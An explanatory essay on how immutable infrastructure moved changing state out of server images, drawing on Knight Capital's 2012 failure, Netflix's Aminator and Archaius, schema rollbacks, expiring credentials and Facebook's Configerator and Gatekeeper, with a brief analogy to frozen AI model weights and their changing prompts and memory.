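# How immutable infrastructure moved changing state elsewhere, and what that suggests about frozen AI models

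## What immutable infrastructure is, and what it never covered

Immutable infrastructure is a way of running computer systems in which engineers never alter a server once it is in service. To change anything, they build a new server from a fixed template, called an image, move the traffic to it and destroy the old one. The practice got its name in 2012 and 2013 and suits cloud computing, where servers are easy to create and discard. Its main attraction is that engineers can know what is on a machine. But a running server also reads things not in its image, such as databases, settings, passwords and switches that turn features on and off. Those keep changing, and the server's behaviour changes with them. Similarly, in some AI systems now, the trained model stays fixed while the instructions and stored notes around it change.

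### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in one morning because of two faults, one in the software installed on a server and one in how its servers read a signal from outside. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

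Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Some of that went through SMARS, an automated router on eight servers, which took in "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and sent "child" orders to trading venues to fill them. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight had written new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. Knight intended this code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed. The new code also reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so that "yes" would now mean the new programme. Reusing the flag was safe on any server from which Power Peg had been removed.

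Power Peg was also broken. It had once counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the code and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth read the same flag, ran Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, with no count to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion in unintended short positions.

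If Knight had built all eight servers from one image and replaced them all, the eighth would have matched the other seven. But this would not have fixed the problem with the flag. While trying to stop the losses, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven good servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, and Power Peg was still on those servers, so those servers began to do what the eighth was doing. With images, the equivalent step is rolling back to the previous image. That would have been quicker and tidier, but it would have had the same result, because the previous image would have contained Power Peg and orders would still have carried the flag.

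So a single image would probably have saved Knight that morning, but it would have left in place a flag whose meaning depended on which version of the code read it. The SEC listed mostly routine remedies: a second review of the deployment, a retest of Power Peg in 2005, and a procedure for reading the 97 automatic e-mails that reported the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened.

### The vocabulary of 2012 and 2013

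People had long complained about servers that differed from their neighbours without anyone knowing. In July 2012 Martin Fowler, a writer on software at the consultancy Thoughtworks, called the bad cases "snowflake servers", meaning machines that years of manual changes have made unique and impossible to reproduce. Pulumi's *What Is Immutable Infrastructure?*, a software vendor's guide that traces these terms, quotes his verdict that a snowflake is "good for a ski resort, bad for a data center".

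*Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, an essay by a different Fowler (Chad Fowler, 2013), describes how a server gets into that condition. He recalled the quick edit to a settings file that ends an outage at night, which everyone means to write up afterwards. Scheduled jobs appear that only one person understands. Eventually nobody dares to change or replace the machine, because nobody knows everything it does.

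This process is called configuration drift. Martin Fowler (2012), in *Phoenix Server*, defined it as ad hoc changes to a system's configuration "that go unrecorded". By this definition, a change that somebody planned, reviewed and logged is not drift, however much it alters what the system does. Usage has since loosened. According to Infrastructure as Code, the website of a book on the subject, engineers used the phrase for inconsistencies between servers in different environments, and now use it for a mismatch between the code that describes an infrastructure and what is actually running. The stricter 2012 sense is worth keeping, because otherwise "drift" comes to mean any change that somebody dislikes.

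Before anyone proposed freezing servers, teams usually relied on software that kept correcting them. Tools such as Puppet, Chef and CFEngine hold a written specification and reapply it to every machine, on a schedule or whenever the specification changes. Kief Morris, also of Thoughtworks, explained in *Configuration Synchronization* (2013) why this approach misses some changes. A tool corrects only what its specification mentions, and specifying everything on a server is far too much work, so teams put nearly all their effort into the small part they care about most. Software packages bring in other packages that nobody listed, and these may change without notice. Specifying everything that should not be on the server is even harder, because the list is endless. As a result, a server may drift further from its intended state the longer it runs.

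Engineers avoid this problem with a phoenix server, which they destroy at regular intervals and rebuild from a known starting point. Rebuilding removes stray changes, including any that no tool had tracked. Martin Fowler credited the name to a colleague, Kornelis Sietsma.

The immutable server goes one step further. Morris (2013), in *Immutable Server*, described a machine that "once deployed, is never modified, merely replaced with a new updated instance", and credited the term to another colleague, Ben Butler-Cole. (The article appeared on Martin Fowler's website and people often attribute it to him, but the site's 2013 index gives Morris the byline.) Engineers may still run their configuration tools on a phoenix during its short life, but not on an immutable server, because each run could introduce an untested change. Some people treated the terms as synonyms. *immutable servers* (2012),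 an entry in Thoughtworks' published list of recommended techniques, first appeared in October 2012, eight months before Morris's article, and its May 2013 text gives "phoenix servers" as another name.

Replacement is practical because engineers can start each new server from an image, a stored copy of a complete, ready-to-run system. According to Pulumi, an image usually contains the operating system, security patches, monitoring software and any other programs the application needs. Engineers make each change to the image, run automated tests on it, and start new servers from it only if the tests pass.

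Ten days after Morris's article, Chad Fowler extended the idea from servers to "immutable infrastructure". He modeled it on functional programming, in which a program does not change a value after creating it but makes a new one instead. Programmers who work this way say their programs are easier to reason about and harder to break. Fowler acknowledged that this belief rested on "informal empirical evidence" and that his own company had been moving toward immutable infrastructure for only four months.

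A related term, from a different line of work, is the feature flag, a setting that a program reads while running to turn a piece of installed code on or off. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, illustrated it with an imaginary town-planning game. The developers want to rewrite one algorithm, which will take weeks, without disturbing their colleagues. They put both versions in the same program, which runs the new one if the flag is on and the old one otherwise. At first a developer sets the flag by editing the code. Soon the program looks it up in a table outside the code, and the team can then turn the new algorithm on for its own staff, next for a random 1 per cent of players, and finally for everybody, without changing the installed program.

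Hodgson also described flags that stay in use long after a launch, such as "kill switches" that let operators shut down inessential features under heavy load. Operators need to flip these quickly, without having to release new software. He acknowledged that when a team uses flags to hide unfinished work, it ships untested code to live servers, where it lies dormant and may never run. Power Peg was also dormant code, but it had been finished and then abandoned, and the switch that activated it was still in place.

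### What counts as a server's state

Morris did not claim that an image contains everything. In *Immutable Server* he gave a formula for the complete state of a phoenix server:

complete state = base image + automated configuration management + data

A footnote defines "data" to include database files and anything else the application manages, state that builds up while programs run, log files, and "externally supplied configuration". An immutable server has no middle term, because nobody runs configuration tools on it after it starts. It consists of the image and the data, which includes the settings.

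Morris wrote that servers doing the same job differ mainly in their configuration, which "should come from outside the server". A cloud platform can supply these settings when a new server starts, or the server can fetch them from a central registry (he mentions ZooKeeper, which stores settings shared by many servers). Data worth keeping goes to network storage, a disk that can outlive the server, or a database service that someone else maintains.

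He warned that teams should keep such settings few and narrow, and should run changes to them through automated tests "where feasible". His rule for the image is stricter, because no new server can start until the tests pass. The founding description therefore required testing for the part that engineers freeze, but only recommended it for the part they leave changeable.

Vendors' summaries can leave this out. Near the top of its guide, Pulumi says that a machine which never changes after it starts "has nothing to drift to". Further down, in answer to a question, it acknowledges that drift is still possible, because a managed service can replace a password or key and an outside process can alter a resource. The second statement is more accurate. Pulumi also sells software that detects drift, which gives it a reason to make both statements.

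### The dispute over the word "immutable"

Some months after his essay, Chad Fowler joined Mitchell Hashimoto in defending the idea against Mark Burgess in InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*. None of the three was neutral. Fowler had already argued for the idea, Hashimoto had created the image-building tool Packer, and Burgess had founded CFEngine, one of the tools for correcting servers that immutable servers would replace.

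Burgess called the word "immutable" a misnomer. Infrastructure that really could not change would be useless, because nothing would happen on it. A server receives its network address after it starts, and programs on it launch, crash and fail to launch. He asked which changes were allowed, and why an automatic network service may alter a machine when a configuration tool may not. He also objected that rebuilding a server to fix a small fault was like buying a new car because of a flat tyre, and that throwing the broken machine away destroys evidence of what went wrong.

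Burgess's more serious point was that people who know which image a machine came from tend to think they know its state. But state also depends on everything that happens to the machine once it is running, and he called forgetting this "a naive view of state". He favored combining a partly prepared image with continuous correction of the rest.

Chad Fowler argued that servers are easier to understand, audit and reproduce if nobody changes them. He said he grew more afraid of a system the longer it ran. He wanted no exceptions, because a half-immutable server might give its owners false confidence, and he said an engineer who had to repair a live machine in an emergency should mark it for replacement. Hashimoto compared an image to a compiled program. A configuration tool that works today may produce a different result in a few months, because the packages it fetches may have changed, but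 an image's contents are fixed when engineers build it. Engineers can therefore give the image a version label, and tests on it predict well how it will behave in service. If a new version causes problems, they can start servers from the previous image, which Hashimoto said had saved his company from serious trouble a few times.

Hashimoto conceded points that Burgess could have used in his own argument. Without discipline, immutable servers can make inconsistency worse, because a team may leave several versions of an image running side by side with no tool correcting them. A server still running last month's image would repeat the problem of Knight's eighth server. Machines that hold data are also much harder to replace this way, since destroying the server may destroy the data. Chad Fowler called his relational databases "cheats" and left them to an outside service. Years later, on the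 podcast CaSE, he remarked that a system can get worse even when nobody touches it, because of a memory leak or a break-in. He offered this as a reason to replace servers often, but it is very close to what Burgess had said about state.

The two sides were mostly describing different things. Fowler and Hashimoto were right that an image is easier to test, label and restore than a machine that people keep editing. Burgess was right about the running system, of which the image is one part. But he was wrong to doubt that the practice could become mainstream unless all software became stateless, meaning that it kept nothing from one request to the next. Containers, which are packaged programs that run from images and that operators expect to discard, have since made the practice ordinary. Software did not become stateless first, and engineers moved the state elsewhere.

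Knight shows that Hashimoto's two best arguments, on testing and rollback, need qualifying. Testing an image predicts its behaviour only under the settings and data used in the test. A rollback restores the earlier image but doesn't change anything the image reads.

### A notation and three claims

A line of notation keeps these parts separate:

behaviour = f(artefact, outside state, request)

The artefact is the part that engineers build once, test and then leave unchanged, such as a server image or a released program. Outside state is everything changeable that the artefact reads while running, including databases, settings, flags and credentials. The request is whatever a user or another system sends at that moment, and f stands for the running of the whole. "Outside" means outside the artefact, not necessarily off the machine, so a file that a program writes to its own server's disk counts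 as outside state. Morris's image is the artefact, and his long list of data is outside state.

In Hodgson's game, the artefact contains both algorithms and the outside state is a single flag. When the flag is switched on, the same request from a player is handled differently. With ten independent flags, one artefact has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations, and a team that tests only a handful of them leaves f untested at the rest. Knight's case fits less neatly because its flag arrived with each order, so strictly it was part of the request. Knight had changed what "yes" meant, and the new meaning applied across its servers only while all of them had the new code.

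An AI system built on a language model divides in the same way. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be treated as the artefact; in a frozen model they are not updated after release. The outside state includes the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. It also includes external memory, which holds text, records or programs that an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with some independence) writes and later retrieves and feeds back to its model. The user's message is the request. An operator can edit the system prompt and change how the product behaves within the hour, and an agent can add to its memory and change how it behaves next week, both without changing the weights.

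People who observe that a frozen system "kept changing anyway" may mean any of three things, and they need different support.

They may mean only that outside state still changes behaviour. This follows from the notation, because if f depends on outside state at all, changing that state can change the result while the artefact stays fixed. A case can show how large the effect was or how fast it spread, but it can add little to the claim itself, which nobody on the InfoQ panel would have denied.

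People who say that immutable infrastructure moved change elsewhere may mean displacement, the claim that freezing the artefact caused changes to happen outside it that would otherwise have happened inside. Supporting this claim requires a before-and-after comparison or testimony from the engineers who moved things. The history of feature flags is a reason for caution. Trunk Based Development's *Feature flags* dates Martin Fowler's first article on them to 29 October 2010, well before Morris wrote about immutable servers. *Flipping Out*, an early account from the photo-sharing site Flickr, describes a motive unrelated to frozen machines. Flickr kept a single line of development, released from it to its live servers several times a day, and needed a way to hide features that would take months to finish. A company with immutable servers and thousands of flags might therefore have had the flags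 anyway. Morris's rule that configuration should come from outside is better evidence because it makes the move part of the method, though it doesn't show what teams went on to do. Knight is no evidence on this point because it altered its servers in place.

Or they may mean drift, in the sense that changes outside go unrecorded or unchecked. Only unrecorded change is drift in Martin Fowler's sense. A setting that somebody logged but nobody tested is a different failure with a different remedy, and it can do just as much damage. Neither failure follows from freezing anything. A settings store can keep a complete history and refuse any change that has not passed a test, and Knight was careless with ordinary code on ordinary servers. To establish drift, one has to find out from change records and incident reports who altered the setting, what testing it had, and whether anyone could tell afterwards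 that it had changed.

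## Where Netflix and Wunderlist put the state their servers no longer held

Imagine a small company that prints photos people upload to its website. At first, one server runs the whole site and stores all the data the program needs to keep, from customers' addresses to the password for the card-payment firm. Engineers log in and change things when they need to. Then the company switches to immutable servers. Each release now destroys the old machines, so anything the company still needs has to be stored elsewhere.

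| Kind of state | On the old server | With immutable servers | Reason to move it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| User records | A database on the same machine, or already on its own | A database service that outlives the web servers | Several web servers need the same records |
| Sessions (who has logged in, what is in the basket) | The program's memory | A shared cache, or a signed cookie in the customer's browser | A customer's next click may reach a different server |
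| Files (the photographs) | A folder on the disk | Network storage | One disk fills up |
| Logs | Files on the disk | A central log server | Engineers want to search all the logs at once |
| Settings (prices, time limits) | A file that engineers edit by hand | Values supplied at launch, or a store that the program consults while running | Engineers want to change many servers together |
| Credentials | Often the same file | A secrets store, which gives them to the running program | Fewer people can read them |

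Morris recommended several of these destinations in *Immutable Server*, including a central server for logs. But as the last column shows, companies often moved state for other reasons. Two web servers running side by side have to share user records and sessions, whether or not anyone edits the machines. Many companies had kept their database on a separate machine for years before 2012, so the user records stayed where they were when the companies froze their web servers.

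Settings are a better test of whether freezing the server pushed change elsewhere. A price list, for example, could be part of the image, but then every price change would need a new image. If a company moved its settings out of the image because building images took too long, that would be direct evidence of displacement. Netflix is a good case to check because its engineers published accounts of both their images and their settings.

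### How Netflix built its images

Netflix put its first service on Amazon's cloud in 2009 and closed its last data centre in January 2016, according to *Continuous Delivery with Spinnaker* (Burns, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), a short book about Netflix's release tools. Netflix wanted to add servers automatically when viewing rose, so new servers had to start quickly from their images, which Amazon calls Amazon Machine Images, or AMIs. According to Netflix's *AMI creation with Aminator* (2013), its engineers decided early that a new server should not depend on outside services, "be they package repositories or configuration services", so the image had to contain everything the server needed.

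Netflix built each image in layers. The first layer was a plain copy of Linux. Netflix then added what most of its services shared, including Java, a web server, monitoring programs and standard settings, and called the result the base image. The last layer was the application. Engineers call making such an image "baking".

In the first version of the process, engineers started a server from the base image, installed the application, removed the traces left by running the machine, and copied the disk. When they kept images in Amazon's file store, this often took 15 to 20 minutes, because the tools had to copy, bundle and upload the whole disk. Netflix said the delay impeded its developers. Amazon then introduced network disks with incremental snapshots, which required much less copying. Netflix's next tool, the Bakery, attached a copy of the base disk to a machine that was already running,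 installed the application on the copy and took a snapshot, all without starting a new server. Aminator, released in March 2013, was a complete rewrite that followed the same steps. It dropped the Bakery's pool of ready disks, which had saved time but was awkward to manage. Other companies also adopted Aminator. *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* (2016), a guide from the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, has engineers run it as a single command.

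By mid-2013 baking was no longer very slow. In *Application Code Deployments with Aminator*, a thread on the tool's mailing list, McFarlane (2013), a developer from another company, asked whether Netflix really baked a new image for every code change, which he had considered doing but expected to take too long. Justin Ryan of Netflix replied that it did, and that adding an application to the base image took no more than five minutes. He thought it "irresponsible" to leave the application out. McFarlane was persuaded, but he still needed a way to get changing settings to the new machines, and said he was looking at Archaius.

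### Why Netflix built Archaius

Archaius is a software library that lets a running program look up properties, which are named values such as a time limit. *Announcing Archaius* (Wang and Tonse, 2012) gives the example of a screen that shows ten film covers in a row. If Netflix decides to show five, an engineer changes a property while the servers keep running.

A program that uses Archaius reads properties from an ordered list of sources, such as a file installed with the program and a database table that the library checks at intervals. If both have a value for the same property, the program uses the one from the source higher in the list. Suppose the file sets the number of covers on a screen to 10, and the table, which is higher, has no entry. The screen shows ten covers. If an engineer enters 5 in the table, the screen shows five after the next check. Engineers can limit a change to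 one server, one region or one group of services. Wang and Tonse also list less visible uses, such as temporarily making a malfunctioning service's logs more detailed.

This seems to conflict with the rule that servers should not depend on a configuration service. The ordered list suggests that the two could be compatible, since a server can start with the values in its image and pick up newer ones later. Airbnb's *Sitar-agent* has since described a similar requirement for the company's own settings system. It explains that settings have to remain available even when the central service is down, because a program can tolerate a slightly old setting but not one it cannot read.

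Wang and Tonse gave several reasons for building the library. Changing a fixed property required a "server push", which reduced the service's availability. Netflix could have sent new settings out to servers in its own data centre, but in the cloud, machines came and went with demand and nobody knew their addresses in advance, so the servers had to fetch the settings themselves. Netflix also wanted different values in different regions and test environments, and a journal of every change so that engineers could match a fault to the property change behind it.

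Slow image-building is not among these reasons. Netflix's engineers complained about slow baking in the Aminator post, but the remedy they described was faster baking. Slow baking may have contributed, but the published record does not show that it did, and the dates do not settle the question. The Bakery had been in use for nearly two years by March 2013, well before Netflix announced Archaius in June 2012. But Netflix had used Archaius internally before announcing it, perhaps since the period of 20-minute bakes.

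The record does support a weaker kind of displacement. In its data centre, Netflix could have sent settings to known servers, but disposable servers needed a shared source to read them from. This changed where the settings were kept and how they reached the servers, but it does not show that anyone would otherwise have changed them by building new images. The complaint about server pushes is also ambiguous, because a "push" could mean replacing servers with new ones or installing a changed file on the old ones and restarting them. The second was a problem long before immutable servers.

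Speed did become an advantage later. *How we learned to stop worrying and start deploying* (Narayanan, 2014) describes the team that ran the service to which all Netflix's viewing devices connect. The team released new code about three times a week. Before each release, an automated trial sent about 1 per cent of traffic to the new version and compared more than 1,500 measurements with the old one. A change made through Archaius spread in minutes, so the team could turn off a troublesome new feature without replacing any servers. That is a good reason to keep run-time properties, but it doesn't establish why Netflix adopted them. If slow rebuilding had been the only reason, the need should have faded as rebuilding got easier. *Managing OS release transitions at Netflix scale* (Hunter, 2018) put the company's total at well over 4,000 deployments a day, yet Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source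 software, recorded changes to Archaius as late as May 2024.

Unlike Netflix, the review site Yelp directly explained why it moved values out of its programs. Its engineers did not want to redeploy an application "just to change the values of some constants" (Nguyen, 2019, *Fast, Safe, and Reliable*), so they built a system that let running programs reload the constants. Hundreds of services came to use it. All Things Distributed's *Continuous Configuration at the Speed of Sound* (2021) gives a similar reason for Amazon, whose engineers wanted to move faster and concluded that they had to update settings separately from code. In both cases the artefact was a released program, and its owners moved values outside it because releasing it again took too much effort. This displacement would have occurred on ordinary servers too, so immutable infrastructure doesn't fully explain it.

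Hashimoto came closest to connecting speed with immutable servers themselves. When InfoQ asked its panel which changes should require a new server, he excluded things people want to change rapidly, such as small configuration changes and new versions of the application. He would freeze the operating system and treat the application as a separate layer, also built once and versioned. Netflix instead put the application in the server image. Two teams could therefore both call their servers immutable and disagree about whether a new version of the application required a new server.

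### Wunderlist's databases

At Wunderlist, the to-do-list company where Chad Fowler was chief technology officer, replacing a server was slower than repairing it. Fowler told the same panel that he therefore allowed emergency repairs, which he called "an ugly optimization". The engineers made these repairs on the server itself, so this was not displacement.

He made a longer-lasting exception for relational databases, the "cheats" that Wunderlist left to Amazon's managed service, RDS. He believed it was possible to run a database on immutable principles, but it had not been worth the effort for Wunderlist, which sold an application, though a company that sold infrastructure might have reason to try. He wanted every part of the system to be either completely replaceable or managed by someone else, and he thought Wunderlist had almost achieved this.

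It was a sensible choice. Customers' lists changed every time somebody ticked off an item, and they had to survive every release. Giving the database to Amazon changed who looked after the machine, but the records were just as changeable as before, and Wunderlist's own programs still wrote to them. Fowler's remark also does not show that the data had previously been on the web servers. It may have moved from one database machine to another.

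Burns and colleagues explain why databases are hard to replace this way. A new web server can start work as soon as its program is running, but a new database server first needs a copy of the data, which can take too long or cost too much if the database is very large. Engineers also can't destroy the old machine until another is ready to accept changes without losing any. Storing the data on a network disk helps, because engineers can attach a recent copy to the new server, but some databases need the speed of a disk inside the machine. They strongly recommend immutable servers for ordinary cloud services and consider databases the most likely exception.

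### Why restoring the old image may not restore the old behaviour

Suppose the photo-printing company keeps each customer's name in one database column, `full_name`, which servers running image 41 read and write. The engineers want letters to greet customers by first name, so image 42 changes the database's schema, the definition of its tables and columns. When the first server starts from image 42, it creates the columns `given_name` and `family_name`, fills them from `full_name` and deletes the old column.

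An hour later, customers report wrong postage charges, which come from an error in image 42. The engineers start servers from image 41, which had worked all week and passed every test. Their code queries the database for `full_name` and gets an error. Customers can no longer open their accounts, which is worse for the company than the wrong postage.

The site's response to a request depends on both the server image and the database schema. Before the release, the site ran image 41 with the old schema. After the rollback, it runs image 41 with the new schema, a combination nobody has tested. The engineers could also restore last night's copy of the database, but they would lose today's orders.

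Problems may start even before the rollback. In what Netflix calls a red/black deployment, engineers start the new servers while the old ones are still working, then switch the old ones off once the new ones are healthy. Both take traffic for a short time, and Burns and colleagues warn that the application must handle this overlap. In the example, the servers still running image 41 would start failing as soon as the first server from image 42 deleted the column.

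Engineers avoid this by spreading the change over several releases, a method they call "expand and contract". They first add the new columns and leave the old one in place. Then they release three images:

| Image | Reads the name from | Writes the name to | Image the engineers can go back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Old column | Old and new columns | 41 |
| 43 | New columns | Old and new columns | 42 |
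| 44 | New columns | New columns | 43 |

Before releasing image 43, they copy all existing names into the new columns. They delete the old column only when they are sure they will not want image 43 again. At each stage they can safely go back one image but not necessarily two. Going back from image 44 to image 42, for instance, would fail for any customer who joined after image 44 went live, because that customer has no entry in the old column.

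Hashimoto acknowledged this limit to InfoQ, saying that many people said "rollback is a lie" and that at some point they were right. But he argued that a team that makes small, gradual changes can still easily go back to a recent version. Making a schema change gradually takes extra work, and the engineers have to plan the steps before they know whether they will need to go back.

### Credentials and the calendar

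Engineers have good reasons to keep passwords and keys out of an image. Anyone who can read the image can copy them, and a company may have hundreds of copies of the image, including old ones saved for rollback. Burns and colleagues describe credentials installed this way as easy to steal and difficult to track. They are also awkward to change. After a theft, the company would have to build a new image with a new password, and rolling back to an older image would then restore the stolen password, which should no longer work.

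A secrets store encrypts credentials and gives them to programs that can prove their identity. The proof can't be another password in the image, since that would be as easy to steal as the first. Cloud providers instead attach an identity to each server when they start it. At Netflix, the release tool Spinnaker signs each group of servers it creates. The servers use that signature to identify themselves to an internal system called Metatron, which then issues their credentials.

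To rotate a password, the store creates a new one, leaves both valid while programs switch over, and then cancels the old one. Some stores, such as Vault from Hashimoto's company HashiCorp, can also create a temporary database account for each program that requests one. The store deletes the account when it expires, so the program has to renew it or request another before then. A thief who copies the password can use it only for a short period.

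The program now has to keep up with changes in the store. Suppose the photo-printing program fetches a database password only when it starts, and the password expires after 30 days. The company replaces its servers every week, so no password gets old enough to expire and nobody notices the fault. In December the company stops releasing software because it is busy printing Christmas cards. Thirty days after the last release, the password expires and the site goes down, although nobody has changed the program, the image or the settings. Replacing the servers would fix the problem for another 30 days, but it might also lead the engineers to wrongly blame the old servers.

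Certificates also expire. A certificate is a signed file that a program uses to prove its identity, with a date after which other programs should reject it. On 6 December 2018, customers of O2, a British mobile network, lost mobile data for most of a day. Up to 32 million people were affected, according to press reports, including customers of smaller companies that used O2's network. SoftBank in Japan had an outage the same day. Ericsson, which supplied equipment to both, said its initial analysis had found an expired certificate in two versions of its software.

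The outage shows that software can fail without anybody changing it. By Ericsson's account, the certificate was in the installed software, so the failure did not come from state that engineers had moved outside. The only thing that had changed was the date. In the notation used here, a server's clock belongs to outside state, and no image can freeze it. O2's equipment was not an immutable server in Morris's sense, but an immutable server can fail the same way. If a certificate is built into an image, every server started from that image will fail at the same moment, when the certificate expires. Keeping the certificate outside lets engineers replace it without building a new image, but a person or program still has to do so.

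### State that engineers chose to keep

People who favour immutable servers can fairly object that none of this counts against the idea. They wanted to separate what should stay fixed from what has to change, not to abolish state, and to make engineers decide which was which. On an old server, a customer's photograph and a forgotten manual edit sit on the same disk, and nobody can be sure which files matter. If every release destroys the disk, engineers have to decide which files to store elsewhere.

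Graham Christensen, a programmer who works on the Linux system NixOS, took this further in *Erase your darlings* (2020). NixOS builds a machine's programs and settings from a written description, but Christensen noticed that files still gathered elsewhere on the disk, many of them left by small setup steps that nobody had written down. So he took a snapshot of the main file system while it was empty, and set the machine to return to that snapshot every time it booted. Separate storage preserved the installed programs, his home directory, and a directory for things he had deliberately chosen to keep, such as the keys that identify the machine to other computers and the details of its saved network connections. If he forgot to list something, he found it missing after the next reboot.

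His method guarantees a complete list of surviving files, which an ordinary server doesn't. But an entry on the list may be a whole directory, and the list doesn't control what a program writes there. It also doesn't cover anything the machine fetches over the network. If a web server wiped its disk at every boot and then read its settings from a shared database, its behavior would still depend on what the database contained at the time.

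So the reply answers well the charge that state outside the image is a failure of the method. Netflix, for example, deliberately kept its settings outside the image and journaled every change, so those changes were not drift in Martin Fowler's sense. A journal helps engineers find a bad change after it has done harm, but it doesn't stop them from making one. Nguyen reported that as Yelp improved the way it deployed code, configuration changes caused a growing share of its outages.

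## How Facebook changes its site without releasing new code

Facebook has moved far more settings out of its programs than Yelp did. Tang, Kooburat and colleagues reported in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) that thousands of engineers were changing the live site's configuration thousands of times a day. Facebook released new code for its web pages only three times a day, according to a 2016 blog review with the same title as the paper.

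Facebook managed its servers with Chef, a tool for correcting running servers, rather than freezing them, as Facebook (2016) explained when it published some of its Chef files. It had previously used CFEngine, Burgess's tool. AIwire (2014) reported that the switch was about 85 per cent complete, and SearchDataCenter's *Facebook completes Chef DevOps migration, shares lessons* reported that the move took three years. Facebook's experience therefore can't show what freezing a server does. The artefact in this case is a released program, and the case shows how much people can change a site between releases.

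Meta still keeps settings apart from code, although it now releases code every few hours. Joe Romano, a Meta engineer, gave several reasons in the Meta Tech Podcast's *Configurations* (2026). Undoing a code release takes time. One setting may control a library that many services share, and those services cannot all release new versions together. Meta also wants to give a feature to a percentage of users rather than a percentage of machines.

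Slow releases therefore led Meta to move settings out of the program, as at Yelp. But even if releases were instant, Meta would want a run-time setting to choose which users get a change, because new code installed on 1 per cent of machines reaches whichever users' requests happen to land there.

### One change, from source to server

Facebook manages these settings with a system called Configerator. Suppose an application collects 50 changes in memory before writing them to disk, and an engineer thinks 500 would be more efficient. She edits a short program, usually in Python, that generates the settings file. When Configerator compiles her program, it runs validators, which are checks that the application's developers wrote. If a validator requires a whole number from 1 to 1,000, it rejects a mistake such as 50,000.

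Her value of 500 passes, and a colleague reviews it as carefully as a code change. If the setting affects the web pages, Configerator also runs automated tests in a sandbox, a small copy of the system without real users.

The next step is a canary test, a trial of the new setting on a few live servers. Each setting has a written plan for this trial. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the trial starts on 20 servers and then moves to a full cluster of several thousand. For each stage, the plan lists the measurements to compare and what counts as a failure, such as users clicking noticeably less than they do on servers with the old setting. In the imaginary case, holding 500 changes might use up the memory on busy servers. The validators and the sandbox would probably miss this, but the canary servers would start to crash, and the tool would restore their old value.

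If the trial goes well, the change joins a queue for Facebook's shared Git repository, which stores every version of every setting. Changes are queued because so many engineers submit them at once. If two changes edit the same lines, Git rejects the later one and its author has to resolve the conflict.

Another program watches the repository and copies each new change to Zeus, Facebook's version of ZooKeeper. Zeus sends the change down a tree of machines. A leader passes it to hundreds of "observers", which notify a small helper program on every server that uses the setting. The application gets the new value from the helper and keeps running.

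The canary test took about ten minutes. Saving the change to the repository then took 5 seconds, copying it to Zeus took another 5 seconds, and sending it to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents took about 4.5 seconds. Testing therefore took roughly forty times as long as the three later steps combined.

Servers receive all changes in the same order but not at the same time, so for a few seconds some use the old value and some the new. The canary test creates the same mixture for ten minutes. Facebook's developers had to make sure that the two values could coexist, just as Netflix's engineers had to make sure that old and new servers could share traffic during a release.

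The 2016 review praised the system but expressed doubt that the canary test could find every problem. A memory leak may take longer than ten minutes to cause visible harm, and a setting that suits one application may overload another that nobody is measuring.

### What configuration controlled

Facebook used the same machinery for much more than small adjustments:

| What engineers controlled | Examples |
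|---|---|
| Product features | Showing a new feature to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of users |
| Experiments | Trying different values on different groups of users |
| Traffic | Moving users from one region to another; turning off demanding features in an emergency |
| Practice for failures | Deliberately causing faults in the live system |
| Monitoring | What data to collect, what counts as an anomaly, whom to wake, when to reboot or reinstall a server automatically |
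| Machine-learning models | Replacing a model, from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes in size |
| Programs' internal behaviour | How much memory to reserve, how much data to fetch in advance |

Facebook distributed trained models as configuration, using a separate file-sharing system for the largest ones. A model's weights were therefore external state for the program that used them. When the system in question is the model itself, the weights are the artefact, because the division depends on which part engineers hold fixed.

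The monitoring rules were also configuration, so an engineer could, without releasing new code, change both how the site behaved and what counted as a sign of a problem.

### How Gatekeeper chooses who sees a feature

Gatekeeper, a tool built on Configerator, manages Facebook's feature flags. Engineers usually release the code for a new feature early, with the feature turned off. The code can sit unused, as Power Peg did at Knight Capital, but engineers use Gatekeeper to turn it on gradually. The feature's developers try it first, then 1, 10 and 100 per cent of employees, then perhaps 5 per cent of users in one region, and finally a growing share of users everywhere. If something goes wrong, an engineer can turn the feature off immediately.

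For each user, Gatekeeper first checks a list of conditions, which Facebook calls restraints. If the user meets them, it then samples at whatever rate the engineers have set. Suppose they want to try a new photo viewer on 1 per cent of users who are in New Zealand and have an Android phone:

show the viewer if (country = New Zealand) and (phone = Android) and (u < 0.01)

Here u is a number between 0 and 1. A common method computes it from the user's account number and the feature's name, using a fixed formula that spreads the results evenly. The same person therefore gets the same answer on every visit.

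A New Zealander with an Android phone and a u of 0.006 sees the new viewer, because she meets both conditions and 0.006 is below 0.01. Her neighbour has the same phone but a u of 0.37, so he sees the old one. A user in Chile with a u of 0.006 also sees the old one, because failing the first condition rules him out regardless of his u.

The 1 per cent applies only to people who meet both conditions. If 200 million people visit the site, 2 million of them from New Zealand and 800,000 of those on Android, about 8,000 people see the viewer, or one visitor in 25,000. Facebook can change the threshold or the conditions without changing the code. Raising the threshold to 0.10 would show the viewer to about 80,000 people, including the original 8,000. Keeping it at 0.01 but removing the phone condition would show it to about 20,000.

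In the earlier notation, the conditions and the threshold count as outside state, while the user's country and phone come with the request. Two people can click the same link at the same moment, reach the same program and get different pages.

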